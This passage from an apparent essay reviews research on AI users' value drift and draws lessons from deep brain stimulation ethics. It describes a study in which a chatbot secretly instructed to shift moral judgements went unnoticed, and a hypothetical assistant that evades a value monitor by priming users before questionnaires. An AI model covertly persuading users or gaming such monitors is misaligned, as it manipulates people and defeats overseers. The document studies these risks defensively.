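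Another experiment found changes that lasted two weeks, but its chatbot was trying to persuade people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5.

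| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer again, so the ratings might have shifted without any persuasion. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. A rise of more than a point is large, but only 26 people contributed to the strictness figures. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion.

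The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants judged particular acts. Someone can become more forgiving of nepotism without caring less about fairness in general. The study is better evidence that a chatbot can change people's judgments of particular acts for two weeks than that it can change their values.

### Studies lasting weeks or months

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study run with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to an AI for five minutes a day on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Their preference for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

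People can change whom they confide in without changing their values. Someone might talk to an AI because it is available at midnight, and still care about friends as much as ever. But the change would make that person harder to monitor. If Nora began to confide in the assistant instead of her sister Ruth, Ruth would know less about her, and Ruth's reports would become less useful when they were most needed.

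Users also seem to disclose more about themselves over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every condition disclosed more as the sessions went on, and they also felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful. The researchers do not claim that closeness caused the disclosure. A user who first mentions ambition in month six may have been ambitious all along, which makes transcripts harder to interpret.

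*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) may be the best template for a trial of value drift. The study adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 as normal. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different points on this scale, and they talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomised whether the model had a memory and whether the topics were emotional or political.

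Unlike ordinary AI use, a trial like this has a start date, a known dose and a comparison group. Researchers could easily add a value questionnaire. But four weeks would be too short to reveal most of an effect that builds up over months.

Participants drop out of longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, then surveyed them again about a year later. Only 439 responded the second time, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. The study linked sustained companionship with lower well-being but did not measure values. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. Suppose values had drifted in 10% of those who returned and 30% of those who did not. The returning participants' answers would show drift in 10%, when the true figure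 for the whole group was about 23%.

### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Companies already hold far more data than any of these trials collected. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations and summarised common patterns, so the researchers did not read chats without permission.

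One thing they looked for was value judgement distortion, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to make judgements that are not true to their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the team rated the potential for distortion instead:

| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
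| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but remains the judge |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI |

Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. In a typical pattern, a user repeatedly asked who was right in a romantic relationship, and the AI called the partner toxic or told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. The team also rated two other kinds of potential distortion, in beliefs and in actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% in software development.

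These figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating them as precise. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale. Because severe cases are so rare, rating a small share of moderate cases one level too high could considerably inflate the number of severe ones.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But if users generally found the flagged conversations unpleasant, they should have rated them lower. User satisfaction is therefore unlikely to help detect distortion.

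A single transcript can show that an AI had an opportunity to influence someone, but not that the person's values drifted. Suppose Nora asks whether it would be selfish to miss a friend's birthday for a work event. The assistant says that she deserves to put herself first, and she thanks it. She may already have decided to go to the work event, or she may ignore the advice, follow it just this once, or begin to put her career before her friends. The transcript would be the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone would need to know her priorities before the conversation and for months afterwards.

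Drift could also occur without any flagged conversations. An assistant that always sounded slightly more enthusiastic about ambitious lesson plans might be rated "none" every day for a year. The researchers looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as expressions of regret, and found them for actions in 0.018% of conversations and for value judgements in none. They note that this is weak evidence of safety, because a user may never notice the change, or may regret it later without telling the AI.

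Linking these ratings across a user's conversations, with the user's consent, would show changes in how much that user delegates. If Nora asked for moral verdicts in a growing share of her conversations, researchers could compare that rise with her value scores.

### Signs that a user might notice

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with how people's thinking changes over many conversations with an AI, rather than with the content of any single one. It describes a loop in which people ask questions that reflect what they already believe, the AI adapts to them and tends to agree, and they come to trust it and check less. Over time they explore fewer alternatives and may grow more confident without having learned anything new.

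Cognitive drift is gradual change in people's beliefs, in how they interpret things, and in how much evidence they require before they feel sure. Behavioural drift is gradual change in what they do, such as delegating more tasks to an AI system or checking fewer of its answers. Neither is the same as value drift. For example, a woman may become much too sure that a diet works while valuing her health exactly as before. But changed beliefs can eventually alter a person's value priorities, and both kinds of drift may be easier to observe than values are.

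The paper suggests that users check, perhaps weekly, for three signs: they keep rephrasing the same question, they always frame an issue the same way, or they keep growing more certain. Someone who notices these signs should stop, or ask the AI for alternatives, edge cases and reasons the current framing might mislead. Fact-checking would not be enough, since even accurate answers can narrow what a person thinks to ask.

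The paper is a framework and a research agenda, and nobody has tested whether the signs it lists detect drift. The signs also have innocent explanations. People may rephrase a question because the first answer was bad, or become certain because they have learned the truth. A bigger problem is that the method relies on people noticing changes in themselves, which they often fail to do.

A program could help by counting how often Nora asks for a counterargument when she discusses a decision. Suppose she does so in 6 of 20 such conversations in her first month and 1 of 20 in her twelfth. With numbers this small, a difference at least as large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Records from several months would be more convincing than a comparison of two.

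A drift measure may track content rather than people. *Auditing cognitive drift in AI-driven recommendation* (2025) proposes a Cognitive Drift Index for recommended feeds. The index averages three scores: how much the emotional tone changes from one round of content to the next, how similar the tags are, and how far attention concentrates on a few categories. Its demonstration used health videos and grouped data on clicks and viewing time, without tracking individuals. Such an index may show that a feed has narrowed even if the viewer's priorities have not changed.

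### When an assistant holds its user in place

A monitor that looks only for change would miss the opposite problem, in which an assistant keeps someone's values from changing when they otherwise would have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero explore this problem with a mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). They work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI assistants.

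In the model, V stands for a person's current values and M for the assistant's picture of those values, built up from past conversations. E stands for the values that would best suit the person's present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random variation, each step works like this:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

As the person learns from experience, they move towards E at a rate w. But the assistant bases its replies on M, its stored picture of the person, and this pulls them back towards M with strength α. The assistant updates M at a rate λ, so if λ is small, M is always out of date.

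When circumstances change steadily, the person's values lag behind them. Solving the equations shows that the assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is how persuasive the assistant is and λ is how quickly it learns. At the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the lag doubles. A more persuasive assistant that learns more slowly, with α at 0.4 and λ at 0.05, would make the lag nine times as long as it would be without an assistant.

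Suppose that after a bereavement, a man's circumstances would lead him to value his family 2 SD more. He learns at a rate of 0.1 a week and uses the persuasive, slow-learning assistant. All the numbers are invented.

| Time since the bereavement | His shift without the assistant | His shift with it | Shift in the assistant's picture of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.3 SD | 0.5 SD | 0.1 SD |
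| 26 weeks | 1.9 SD | 0.7 SD | 0.4 SD |
| 52 weeks | 2.0 SD | 1.0 SD | 0.7 SD |

On a measure where the smallest reliable change is 1.15 SD, a monitor comparing him with his baseline would probably report a change after ten weeks if he had no assistant. With the assistant, it would probably still report him as stable after a year, although the assistant had affected him a great deal.

He would have little reason to complain. In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, and his values stay fairly close to that picture because the assistant keeps pulling them toward it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery would make it harder to escape, because an assistant that seems to agree with everything hides how outdated its picture is.

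The model shows what would happen if assistants pulled people towards their remembered values, but not whether they do. Its result that any such pull is harmful also assumes that a person has a best-fitting set of values, E, to catch up with, and nobody knows what E is for a real person. Some people's values hardly change after a bereavement, so a flat chart is weak evidence that an assistant is holding someone back.

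One proposed remedy is for the assistant to update its picture of the user faster. This shortens the lag in the model, but it might make a real assistant react to every passing mood. The other is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user has fallen behind, which would require the assistant to know what the user's values ought to be.

A monitor can take some simpler precautions. Every few months, Nora could read the assistant's stored notes about her and correct whatever is out of date. A reviewer could use the life events she notes beside her scores to see when a flat score is surprising. In a group study, researchers could compare people who use an assistant with memory and people who use one without. If the people without it changed more after events such as retirement or the birth of a child, the memory would be a plausible reason for the difference.

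### Can brain signals reveal a change in values?

Because people's reports about themselves are unreliable, one alternative is to measure their brain activity. On 11 September 2026, the South Korean university KAIST announced a system called Neural Value Alignment, developed with Microsoft Research Asia. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp.

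In one study, researchers recorded people's brain activity while they watched an AI perform tasks. When the AI pursued the wrong goal, their brains produced a pattern called a reward prediction error. When it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way, their brains produced a different pattern, called a state prediction error. A program learned to distinguish the two. In simulations, an AI that received both signals adapted faster than existing methods, including when the person's goal suddenly changed.

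This system detects a mismatch between what the AI is doing and what the person wants, but not a change in what the person wants. Imagine that an assistant drafts a plan for Nora to seek promotion, and her brain signals that this is the wrong goal. A year later, the assistant drafts a similar plan and the signal is absent. She may have become more ambitious, or she may have got used to such suggestions. The system is also a poor record of mismatches because it is designed to remove them. If the assistant had learned to stop suggesting such plans, the signal would disappear without any change in Nora.

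One way around this would be to show Nora the same set of AI actions every year and see whether her responses change. Nobody has tested this, and it would still have to rule out boredom and familiarity as causes of any change. The goals in such experiments are also closer to getting a drink of water than to loyalty or achievement.

Brain activity sometimes contains information that people's answers do not. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, gave people a drone surveillance task in virtual reality and sometimes showed them false AI cues. When the task was hard and the cue was wrong, a majority vote among eight people was right only 42.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Weighting the votes by how confident people felt raised this to 54.4%. Using only EEG recorded before each response raised it to 68.3%.

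That result is striking, but it came from combining recordings after the event, and the best individuals did better, at 82.6%. The method also depends on knowing the correct answer on every trial, which let the researchers train a program to recognise the brain activity that went with it. Nobody has recordings labelled with a person's true values. The labels would have to come from questionnaires and behaviour, the same imperfect measures that the brain signals were supposed to improve on. For now, EEG is useful for studying momentary reactions but has no clear place in monitoring slow changes in values.

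### AI use compared with brain stimulation

The clinical record offers methods for monitoring AI users, but the two situations differ in ways that affect every part of the design.

| | Deep brain stimulation | AI use | Easier to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | The day a clinician switches the device on | Often gradual and unrecorded | DBS |
| Dose | Current, pulse width and frequency | No agreed unit; topic, memory and time may all matter | DBS |
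| Off switch | Quick, but symptoms return | Cheap for most users, but influence may remain | Depends on the user |
| Informants | Usually a partner who sees the patient daily | People who rarely see the conversations | DBS |
| Comparison group | Few similar patients without a device | Few people untouched by AI, but many who could try different versions | AI, if companies cooperate |

People often start using AI for one purpose and gradually come to use it for another. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of an online community whose members mostly came across AI companionship by accident while using general-purpose assistants. For such users, the date they first asked for personal advice may be a more useful start date than the date they opened an account.

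Time spent may be a poor measure of dose, even though software can record it easily. In the 28-day study, everyone was asked to talk for five minutes a day, and only personal conversations shifted their preferences. An hour of debugging may therefore affect someone's preferences less than a few minutes of talking about their marriage. Besides the model's version, a monitor should record at least the broad topic of each conversation and whether memory was on.

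Most AI users can take a planned break more easily than a Parkinson's patient can switch off a stimulator, but some cannot. Sharma and colleagues found some users who consulted the AI before almost every action and became distressed about message limits. A sudden break could harm these users, and any change in their answers might reflect the distress. A user who stops completely will still encounter AI in search results, at work and in messages from other people.

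Informants' own standards may also change. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that one person's habits can spread through a family, so that relatives also begin to accept weaker evidence, even if they don't use AI themselves. If Nora and Ruth talk every weekend, Ruth's idea of what is normal may shift along with Nora's. An informant who sees the user less often might notice more, and it would help if Ruth recorded specific events instead of general impressions.

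Comparing people who are randomly assigned to different versions of an assistant is more informative than comparing AI users with people who never use AI. Non-users probably differ from users in age, work and attitudes, and they are becoming unusual. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. Random assignment is the one respect in which AI users are much easier to study than patients. The largest home trial of adaptive DBS enrolled 68 people, while a company could include a hundred thousand users in a trial, and none of them would need an operation.

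### Who should run the monitor

The assistant itself is present at every conversation, and researchers are already exploring whether it could do the measuring. For *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers had people chat casually with a chatbot for several weeks, then interviewed them for two hours about its attempt to describe their values. The study concerned how people felt about these descriptions, so it does not establish how accurate they were. If an assistant could describe people's values accurately, users would no longer have to fill in a form every week.

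Such a system would also be measuring its own effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI system helps create the preferences by which people judge it, and that even asking someone what they prefer can shape the answer. They propose limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs. To check such a limit, a system would have to estimate the person's preferences from conversations it has already influenced. If the estimate were out of date, as in the bereavement example, the system might report no change.

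An assistant could also adapt to the monitor without anyone intending it to. Suppose a company regularly retrains its assistant and favours versions that set off fewer alarms. One version shifts users' values but tends to remind them of their old answers shortly before the questionnaire, so it sets off few alarms, as does a version that leaves their values unchanged. If users preferred the version that shifts their values, the company would probably select it and believe it was safe.

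The main defence is to keep the monitor and the assistant apart. As with Nora's baseline, the assistant should not have access to the questions or the dates of the readings. The company should not train it on the alarms, and the user should not ask it for help with the form. Some of the evidence should come from outside the conversations, such as an informant's reports or how the person actually spends time and money. The monitor could still be misled, but an assistant can't easily adapt to a measure it never encounters.

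The company could run the monitor separately from the assistant. It has the usage records, the model versions and the engineers, and the study of Claude conversations shows that a company's own researchers can publish uncomfortable findings. But it also has a financial interest in users liking the product and returning to it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement. Picking the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of such takeovers much. A company therefore can't rely on ordinary training for helpfulness to remove the problem, and it might be slow to look for a change in values that made its customers happier.

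Privacy is a further reason for caution, since advertisers and political campaigns could use a record of a person's values to influence them. An employer that provides the AI has a conflict of interest, because it may be pleased if its staff begin to care more about work and less about family. Staff who knew their manager could see the results would also have good reason to give safe answers.

It is probably best to divide the work. The user, or a clinician or adviser they choose, would keep the values record. The company would supply usage data, such as topics, memory settings and changes of model, but would not see the record. Independent researchers would combine the two for large groups of consenting users and publish only group results. These would also show modest shifts that are hard to detect in one person.

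Independent researchers can do this only if they can get the data. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues think that companies often won't cooperate voluntarily, so they recommend schemes that let users donate their data safely and laws that require companies to report serious anomalies. They point to social media, where limited access and late oversight held research back for years. Donated data might be unrepresentative, because people who volunteer their chat histories may be more careful users than those who don't. But donation is the only one of these options that someone like Nora could use without waiting for a company or a government to act.

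## Judging a change and deciding who may act on it

Suppose that Nora's chart, her sister Ruth and a trial of a non-adaptive assistant all indicate that Nora cares more about achievement than she did, and that the assistant caused the change. This evidence does not show that the change is bad. Her scores would look the same whether the assistant had flattered her into neglecting her friends or had helped her admit that she had always wanted to run a school.

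Researchers have not always separated detecting a change from judging it. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) criticises early interview studies for assuming that changes after DBS were failures of social adjustment. In later interviews, patients judged their own changes in very different ways, which undermined that assumption.

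A change in values can be bad for the person, bad for other people, or in some sense not the person's own. Ordinary evidence, such as debts, injuries and broken promises, can show that a change is bad for the person or for others. Most of the philosophical argument about DBS is about whether a change is the person's own, starting with what people mean when they say a patient has become someone else.

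### Surviving a change and becoming different

Pugh separates two meanings of identity. Numerical identity concerns whether an earlier individual has survived as the person here today, while narrative identity consists of the beliefs, values and desires that make someone who they are. A patient who reports having become "a different person" almost always means a change in narrative identity.

Philosophers disagree about what numerical identity consists in. According to animalism, a person survives as long as the same human animal stays alive, so no stimulator can end a person without killing them. Derek Parfit argued that survival requires psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. On his view, a person must keep, from each day to the next, at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person does.

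Parfit's condition is also easy to meet. If a person permanently lost 1% of these links every day, fewer than 3% of the original ones would remain after a year, but each day would still share 99% of its links with the day before. On this theory, therefore, gradual drift cannot end a person, however far it goes. A sudden change could do so only by destroying about half of the usual links in a day. Pugh thinks severe Alzheimer's disease might break the chain, but finds little evidence that DBS typically has such sweeping effects.

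Survival matters in practice because a person's earlier instructions have authority only if the same person wrote them. Müller and colleagues defend the legal use of advance directives partly by arguing that they benefit patients. Pugh objects that this assumes the psychological theories are wrong. If the person who wrote a directive no longer existed, following it could harm the new person in their place. But DBS patients nearly always survive on both theories, so this dispute rarely affects them.

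Narrative identity changes much more easily, and the change need not be harmful. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that almost everyone has to revise it at some time, for instance after a divorce or a partner's death. They would ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

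### Four standards, applied to Janet

Janet, the Amsterdam patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, stopped putting friendship first after DBS. On the whole, she thought this was who she really was. I assume here that her priorities changed and that she didn't only lose an old anxiety. Philosophers have proposed at least four ways to decide whether such a change is a person's own.

**Present endorsement.** Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. On his account, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to have. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, apply this to patients with brain implants, and it handles some of the worst cases well. One man, notoriously stingy according to his family, began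 gambling within a month of starting stimulation. He had to sell his house, his wife wanted a divorce, and he attempted suicide three times. It is hard to believe that he wanted the desire that was driving him. (The urge stopped after doctors changed his Parkinson's drugs, so stimulation was at most part of the cause.)

Janet mostly accepts her new priorities, so by this standard they are hers. But the treatment may also have altered the desires she uses to judge them. Pugh separates changes in behaviour, which leave patients able to judge their treatment by their own values, from changes in the values themselves, which alter the basis of the judgement. Endorsement is therefore a poor guide to changes in values, though it is a good guide to changes in behaviour.

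The source of a change is hard to observe. Beeker and colleagues discuss a patient who began writing religious poems although he had never shown interest in religion. They could not tell whether this was a manic fancy or a wish he had long suppressed.

**Fit with earlier values.** Witt and colleagues, whose proposal Pugh describes, worry most about changes to the core attitudes on which a person's other attitudes rest. If loyalty to friends was one of Janet's core attitudes, losing it counts against the change. This test has a clear advantage over asking Janet what she thinks now, because stimulation cannot have influenced the values she held before surgery.

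This standard can wrongly reject a change because it conflicts with the person's earlier values. If illness had made Janet compliant, the standard would favour her compliant self over her recovered one. It would also count against a new parent who stops caring about promotion. Beeker and colleagues argue that severe illness can legitimately change what people want, and that no practical test separates such changes from inauthentic ones. They fear that doctors would call a choice inauthentic mainly when they disagreed with it. Psychological research that Pugh cites supports this worry, since people tend to believe that everyone's "true self", including their own, is morally good. A friend who dislikes how Janet has changed will therefore easily conclude that the change is inauthentic.

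**A coherent life story.** Marya Schechtman argues that people's identities lie in the stories by which they make sense of their lives. A person must be able to explain why their story goes as it does, and the story must fit the facts. Janet has such a story, in which the disorder made her adapt too much to others and treatment freed her. Schechtman doubts that changes after DBS will generally meet these conditions. If the current directly produced a new motive, the patient may have no explanation of it that is both personal and true.

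Baylis (2013) disagrees in *I Am Who I Am*. In her relational account, people build their identities with others and keep changing them throughout life. The decision to have DBS surgery can itself explain what followed. Baylis considers the claim that DBS threatens identity false, misdirected or trivially true. It is false because it overlooks how identities normally develop, and misdirected because the real threat is discrimination against people with disabilities. It is trivially true if it means only that DBS can disrupt a life story, since any dramatic event can do that. When stimulation does disrupt someone's story, she would ask what has happened to their agency, meaning their ability to make informed and rational choices.

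Baylis's question is useful, but neither account deals with how easily people produce coherent stories. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, and combine both into a single coherent story. Janet's explanation would sound just as good if the stimulation had merely dulled her interest in people. Requiring others to accept the story adds an outside check, but Pugh warns that they may accept it only if they approve of the new values.

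**The way the change came about.** David DeGrazia holds that people can remake themselves authentically if they do so through autonomous choices. Janet chose DBS to be rid of her compulsions, not to care less about her friends, so she meets this standard only partly at best. The standard seems well suited to AI users because it distinguishes a person who weighed an argument and accepted it from one who gave way to months of flattery.

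However, people's values mostly come from influences they didn't choose, such as parents, illness and chance. A test strict enough to reject Janet's change would also reject much of what other people care about. The test also requires knowing what caused the change, which is often impossible to establish for one person.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu combine parts of these standards. They hold that some of a person's character is more or less fixed, but people can choose which parts to develop and which to play down. A radical change can therefore be authentic if enough stable values and beliefs remain to make sense of it. Perhaps Janet had always valued honesty and now gives it more weight. This account is the most plausible, although it sets no clear limit on how much may change. It also makes a broad baseline more useful, because a reviewer would need to know what else Janet cared about before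 treatment.

The standards fail for different reasons, so we should apply all of them. If a woman endorses a change, can connect it to something she valued before, and gives reasons that hold up when checked, other people have little ground for interfering. If she endorses it but can't connect it to her earlier values or give reasons that hold up, somebody should at least talk to her about it.

### The Dutch patient who chose mania

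In one well-known case, doctors had to decide whether to consult a patient with his brain stimulation on or off. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who entered hospital in a manic state three years after starting subthalamic stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, had run up serious debts and was not competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help.

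Adjusting the stimulator restored his normal mood, insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement. In their later account, Leentjens and colleagues add that the gap between the two had narrowed as his disease progressed.

He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. After a thorough ethical review, his doctors judged him competent when he was not receiving stimulation and asked him to choose. He chose the ward, and the authorities then legally committed him to it.

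The Dutch patient's doctors asked him with the stimulation off because consent is valid only from someone able to give it. Meier and D'Sa use the example of the law of England and Wales, which requires a person to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The Dutch patient was competent only without stimulation, whereas a woman with epilepsy might be able to weigh a complex decision only while her stimulator was preventing seizures. The off state was the right one for this man because he could reason in it, not because it revealed his real self.

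However, he was not in a neutral state when he made the choice. He was suffering from the disability that one of the options would relieve, and he could only remember the mania. But he knew both conditions from experience, which few patients do when they consent to a treatment.

He was also choosing to lose his competence, and with it the ability to reconsider. Once he was manic, his doctors could not treat a protest against the ward as an ordinary change of mind, or take contentment as confirmation that he had chosen well. As a safeguard, he and his doctors could agree in advance on dates when the doctors would briefly restore his clear state and ask him again. Each time would put him through a spell of severe disability, so he should decide how often it was worth doing.

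The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer reads the case as a conflict between autonomy and authenticity. In her view, the man felt authentic with the stimulation on and estranged from himself with it off, so he gave up the ability to decide for himself in order to feel like himself. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls such readings somewhat speculative, because Kraemer relies on a single patient's testimony and another philosopher, Walter Glannon, treats the case as one about autonomy. A simpler explanation is that the man preferred walking to lying in bed.

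Even so, as Kraemer points out, people may feel most like themselves when they are least able to judge, and alienated when they are thinking clearly. If her reading is right, a monitor that treated alienation as a warning sign would have raised the alarm at the one time when this man could make his own decisions.

### When a person gives two competent answers

Other patients may be competent in both states but choose differently in each. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease who also has bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she refuses a long operation that might remove the tumour. With it off, she understands the facts equally well but feels able to face the operation.

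They recommend offering patients the chance to answer in both states, with enough time in between for the effects to wear off or build up. If the answers match, nobody needs to look further. If they differ, the clinician and patient have five options:

| Which answer to follow | Reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one given in the usual device state | The patient will probably live with the result in that state | The settings may have to change later |
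| The latest one | The patient has had the most time to think | The patient may have spent very little time in that state |
| The earliest one | The patient usually gives it in the usual state | The patient has had the least time and information |
| The one given after reading the reasons recorded in the other state | It brings both sets of reasons together | The patient must still read them in one state or the other |
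| None: redesign the treatments until one appeals in both states | It removes the conflict | Such a treatment may not exist |

Meier and D'Sa do not say which option is best in general, because ranking them would require a theory of authenticity. They are firm that clinicians may inform and recommend but may not insist that a competent patient change the settings. They also think the check is less suitable when DBS treats a psychiatric disorder, since switching off the stimulation could cause extreme distress or danger.

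The fourth option is the easiest to adapt for AI users. If Nora were deciding whether to apply for a promotion, she could write down her decision and reasons before a planned break from the assistant, and again near its end. She would compare the two versions only after writing the second. The break might reveal which reasons persuade her only when she is talking to the assistant every day, though it would not restore her earlier self.

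### Consent to losing a device

In the Dutch case, doctors followed the patient's advance choice about which state he would live in. A different problem arises when someone agrees to give up a device and later wants to keep it. A woman known as Patient R had an implant that predicted her epileptic seizures and warned her to take medication. Its removal was not voluntary, and she described it as losing "a part of me" that nothing could replace. Her implant and her words closely resemble those of Patient 6 in the Australian trial. The two may be the same woman, so it is safer to treat their accounts as one piece of evidence.

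Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, use her case to argue that consent to removal can lose some of its authority. Their argument has four steps:

1. Before surgery, nobody can know what living with the device will be like.
2. After long use, the person may depend on it, act through it without noticing it, and experience it as part of herself.
3. Its removal is then no longer what she agreed to. She consented to lose a piece of medical equipment, and she would now lose part of her ability to act.
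4. Her original consent to the implant and the study is still valid, but it cannot settle the question of removal by itself, so the team must ask her again.

Zhao and Lin accept that a life-changing experience alone would not be enough, since serious illness and childbirth also change people. They consider the situation distinctive because it combines a direct link to the brain, lasting dependence, a feeling that the device is part of oneself, and the prospect of losing it. An AI assistant has no direct link to the brain, so the argument does not apply to it without changes, even if its user depends on it heavily.

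They want research teams to ask for consent again on at least four occasions: when the participant can control the device reliably, when she reports that it has affected her life or sense of self, when the trial is about to end, and whenever she says she wants to keep or remove it. Leaving a study should not automatically mean surgery to remove the device. She should normally be able to keep it if she is attached to it and wants to keep it, it is safe to keep, and somebody can maintain it. But electrodes can shift or become infected, manufacturers can close, and an old implant can make it harder to fit a better one.

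The argument rests on a few cases and interviews, and Zhao and Lin do not estimate how often people become attached in this way. The second step is also open to two interpretations. Patient R's attachment may have been a good reason to let her keep the device, because she knew by then what it did for her, or it may have been approval that the device itself had produced. We cannot tell which from her feelings alone, although losing the device would have hurt her either way.

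Advance instructions exist for this kind of change. Before surgery, a participant could instruct the surgeon to remove the device later even if she has become attached to it. Ethicists call such a document a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Someone who expects her future preferences to be distorted has a good reason to sign one.

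Zhao and Lin answer that advance directives are not generally binding on a competent person who has changed her mind, and that a new preference about a device does not prove incompetence. They are right that the final decision should be hers. A surgeon could hardly operate on a competent woman who refuses, whatever she signed three years earlier. But the earlier document is still evidence of what she wanted before the device could influence her, and she can use it to request in advance a delay, a conversation or a second opinion before anyone acts on her new wishes. It is reasonable to ask a competent person to consider her earlier wishes, as long as she remains free to reject them.

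### Graded responses

Anyone who finds a possible change should start with the least intrusive response, and needs better evidence for each more intrusive one. The scheme below is an untested proposal.

| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the person | One alarm, or a specific concern from an informant | Whoever the person has chosen to read the record |
| Measure again | The same | The person |
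| Adjust the machine | A repeated alarm, or a harm that the machine could plausibly have caused | The person, with advice from a clinician or technical adviser |
| Pause its use | A confirmed change with serious harm, or a planned test of the cause | The person, or whoever has legal authority if the person lacks capacity |
| Seek independent review | Lasting disagreement, doubt about capacity, or a conflict of interest | The person or the informant may ask, and the reviewers advise |

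The first step is to tell the person, because the values are theirs and they may know why their answers changed. The message should include how likely the alarm is to be false. For example, it would be accurate to write, "Your answers about achievement have risen, which may be noise." Telling them that the assistant has changed them would be unjustified at this stage and might itself alter their next answers.

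Adjustment can often remove a harm while keeping the benefit. In the studies that Lellis and colleagues review, doctors relieved some patients' mania this way. Beeker and colleagues think the doctors in the cases they examined were right to continue stimulation while adjusting it or changing the drugs, because better movement gave patients more control over their lives in the long run. They would also accept mild lasting side effects if the patient agreed. An AI user could correct the assistant's stored notes, turn off its memory for personal topics or ask it for counterarguments.

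Pausing the machine is more disruptive, so patients and heavily dependent AI users both need a plan for the time without it. For example, the AI user could arrange in advance to discuss decisions with a friend.

In an emergency, such as when a man is suicidal or is giving away his savings during a manic episode, his family should call a doctor at once, without waiting for a second alarm. The danger or his inability to decide justifies acting, and would do so even if his values had not changed.

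If Nora is competent, has seen the evidence and is happy with her new priorities, the decision is hers. Ruth may argue with her but not overrule her. Harm to other people can be a separate reason to act, as it can be for someone who has never used an assistant.

Independent reviewers are most useful when the people involved cannot agree or have something to gain. For brain implants, Zhao and Lin suggest a panel that includes a neurologist or neurosurgeon, a rehabilitation specialist, a psychologist or psychiatrist, an ethicist, an engineer and a member from outside the research team. Few AI users could assemble such a group. A smaller panel might have one person who knows how values are measured and one who knows the product but does not work for the company that makes it, with a clinician added if anyone doubts the user's capacity.

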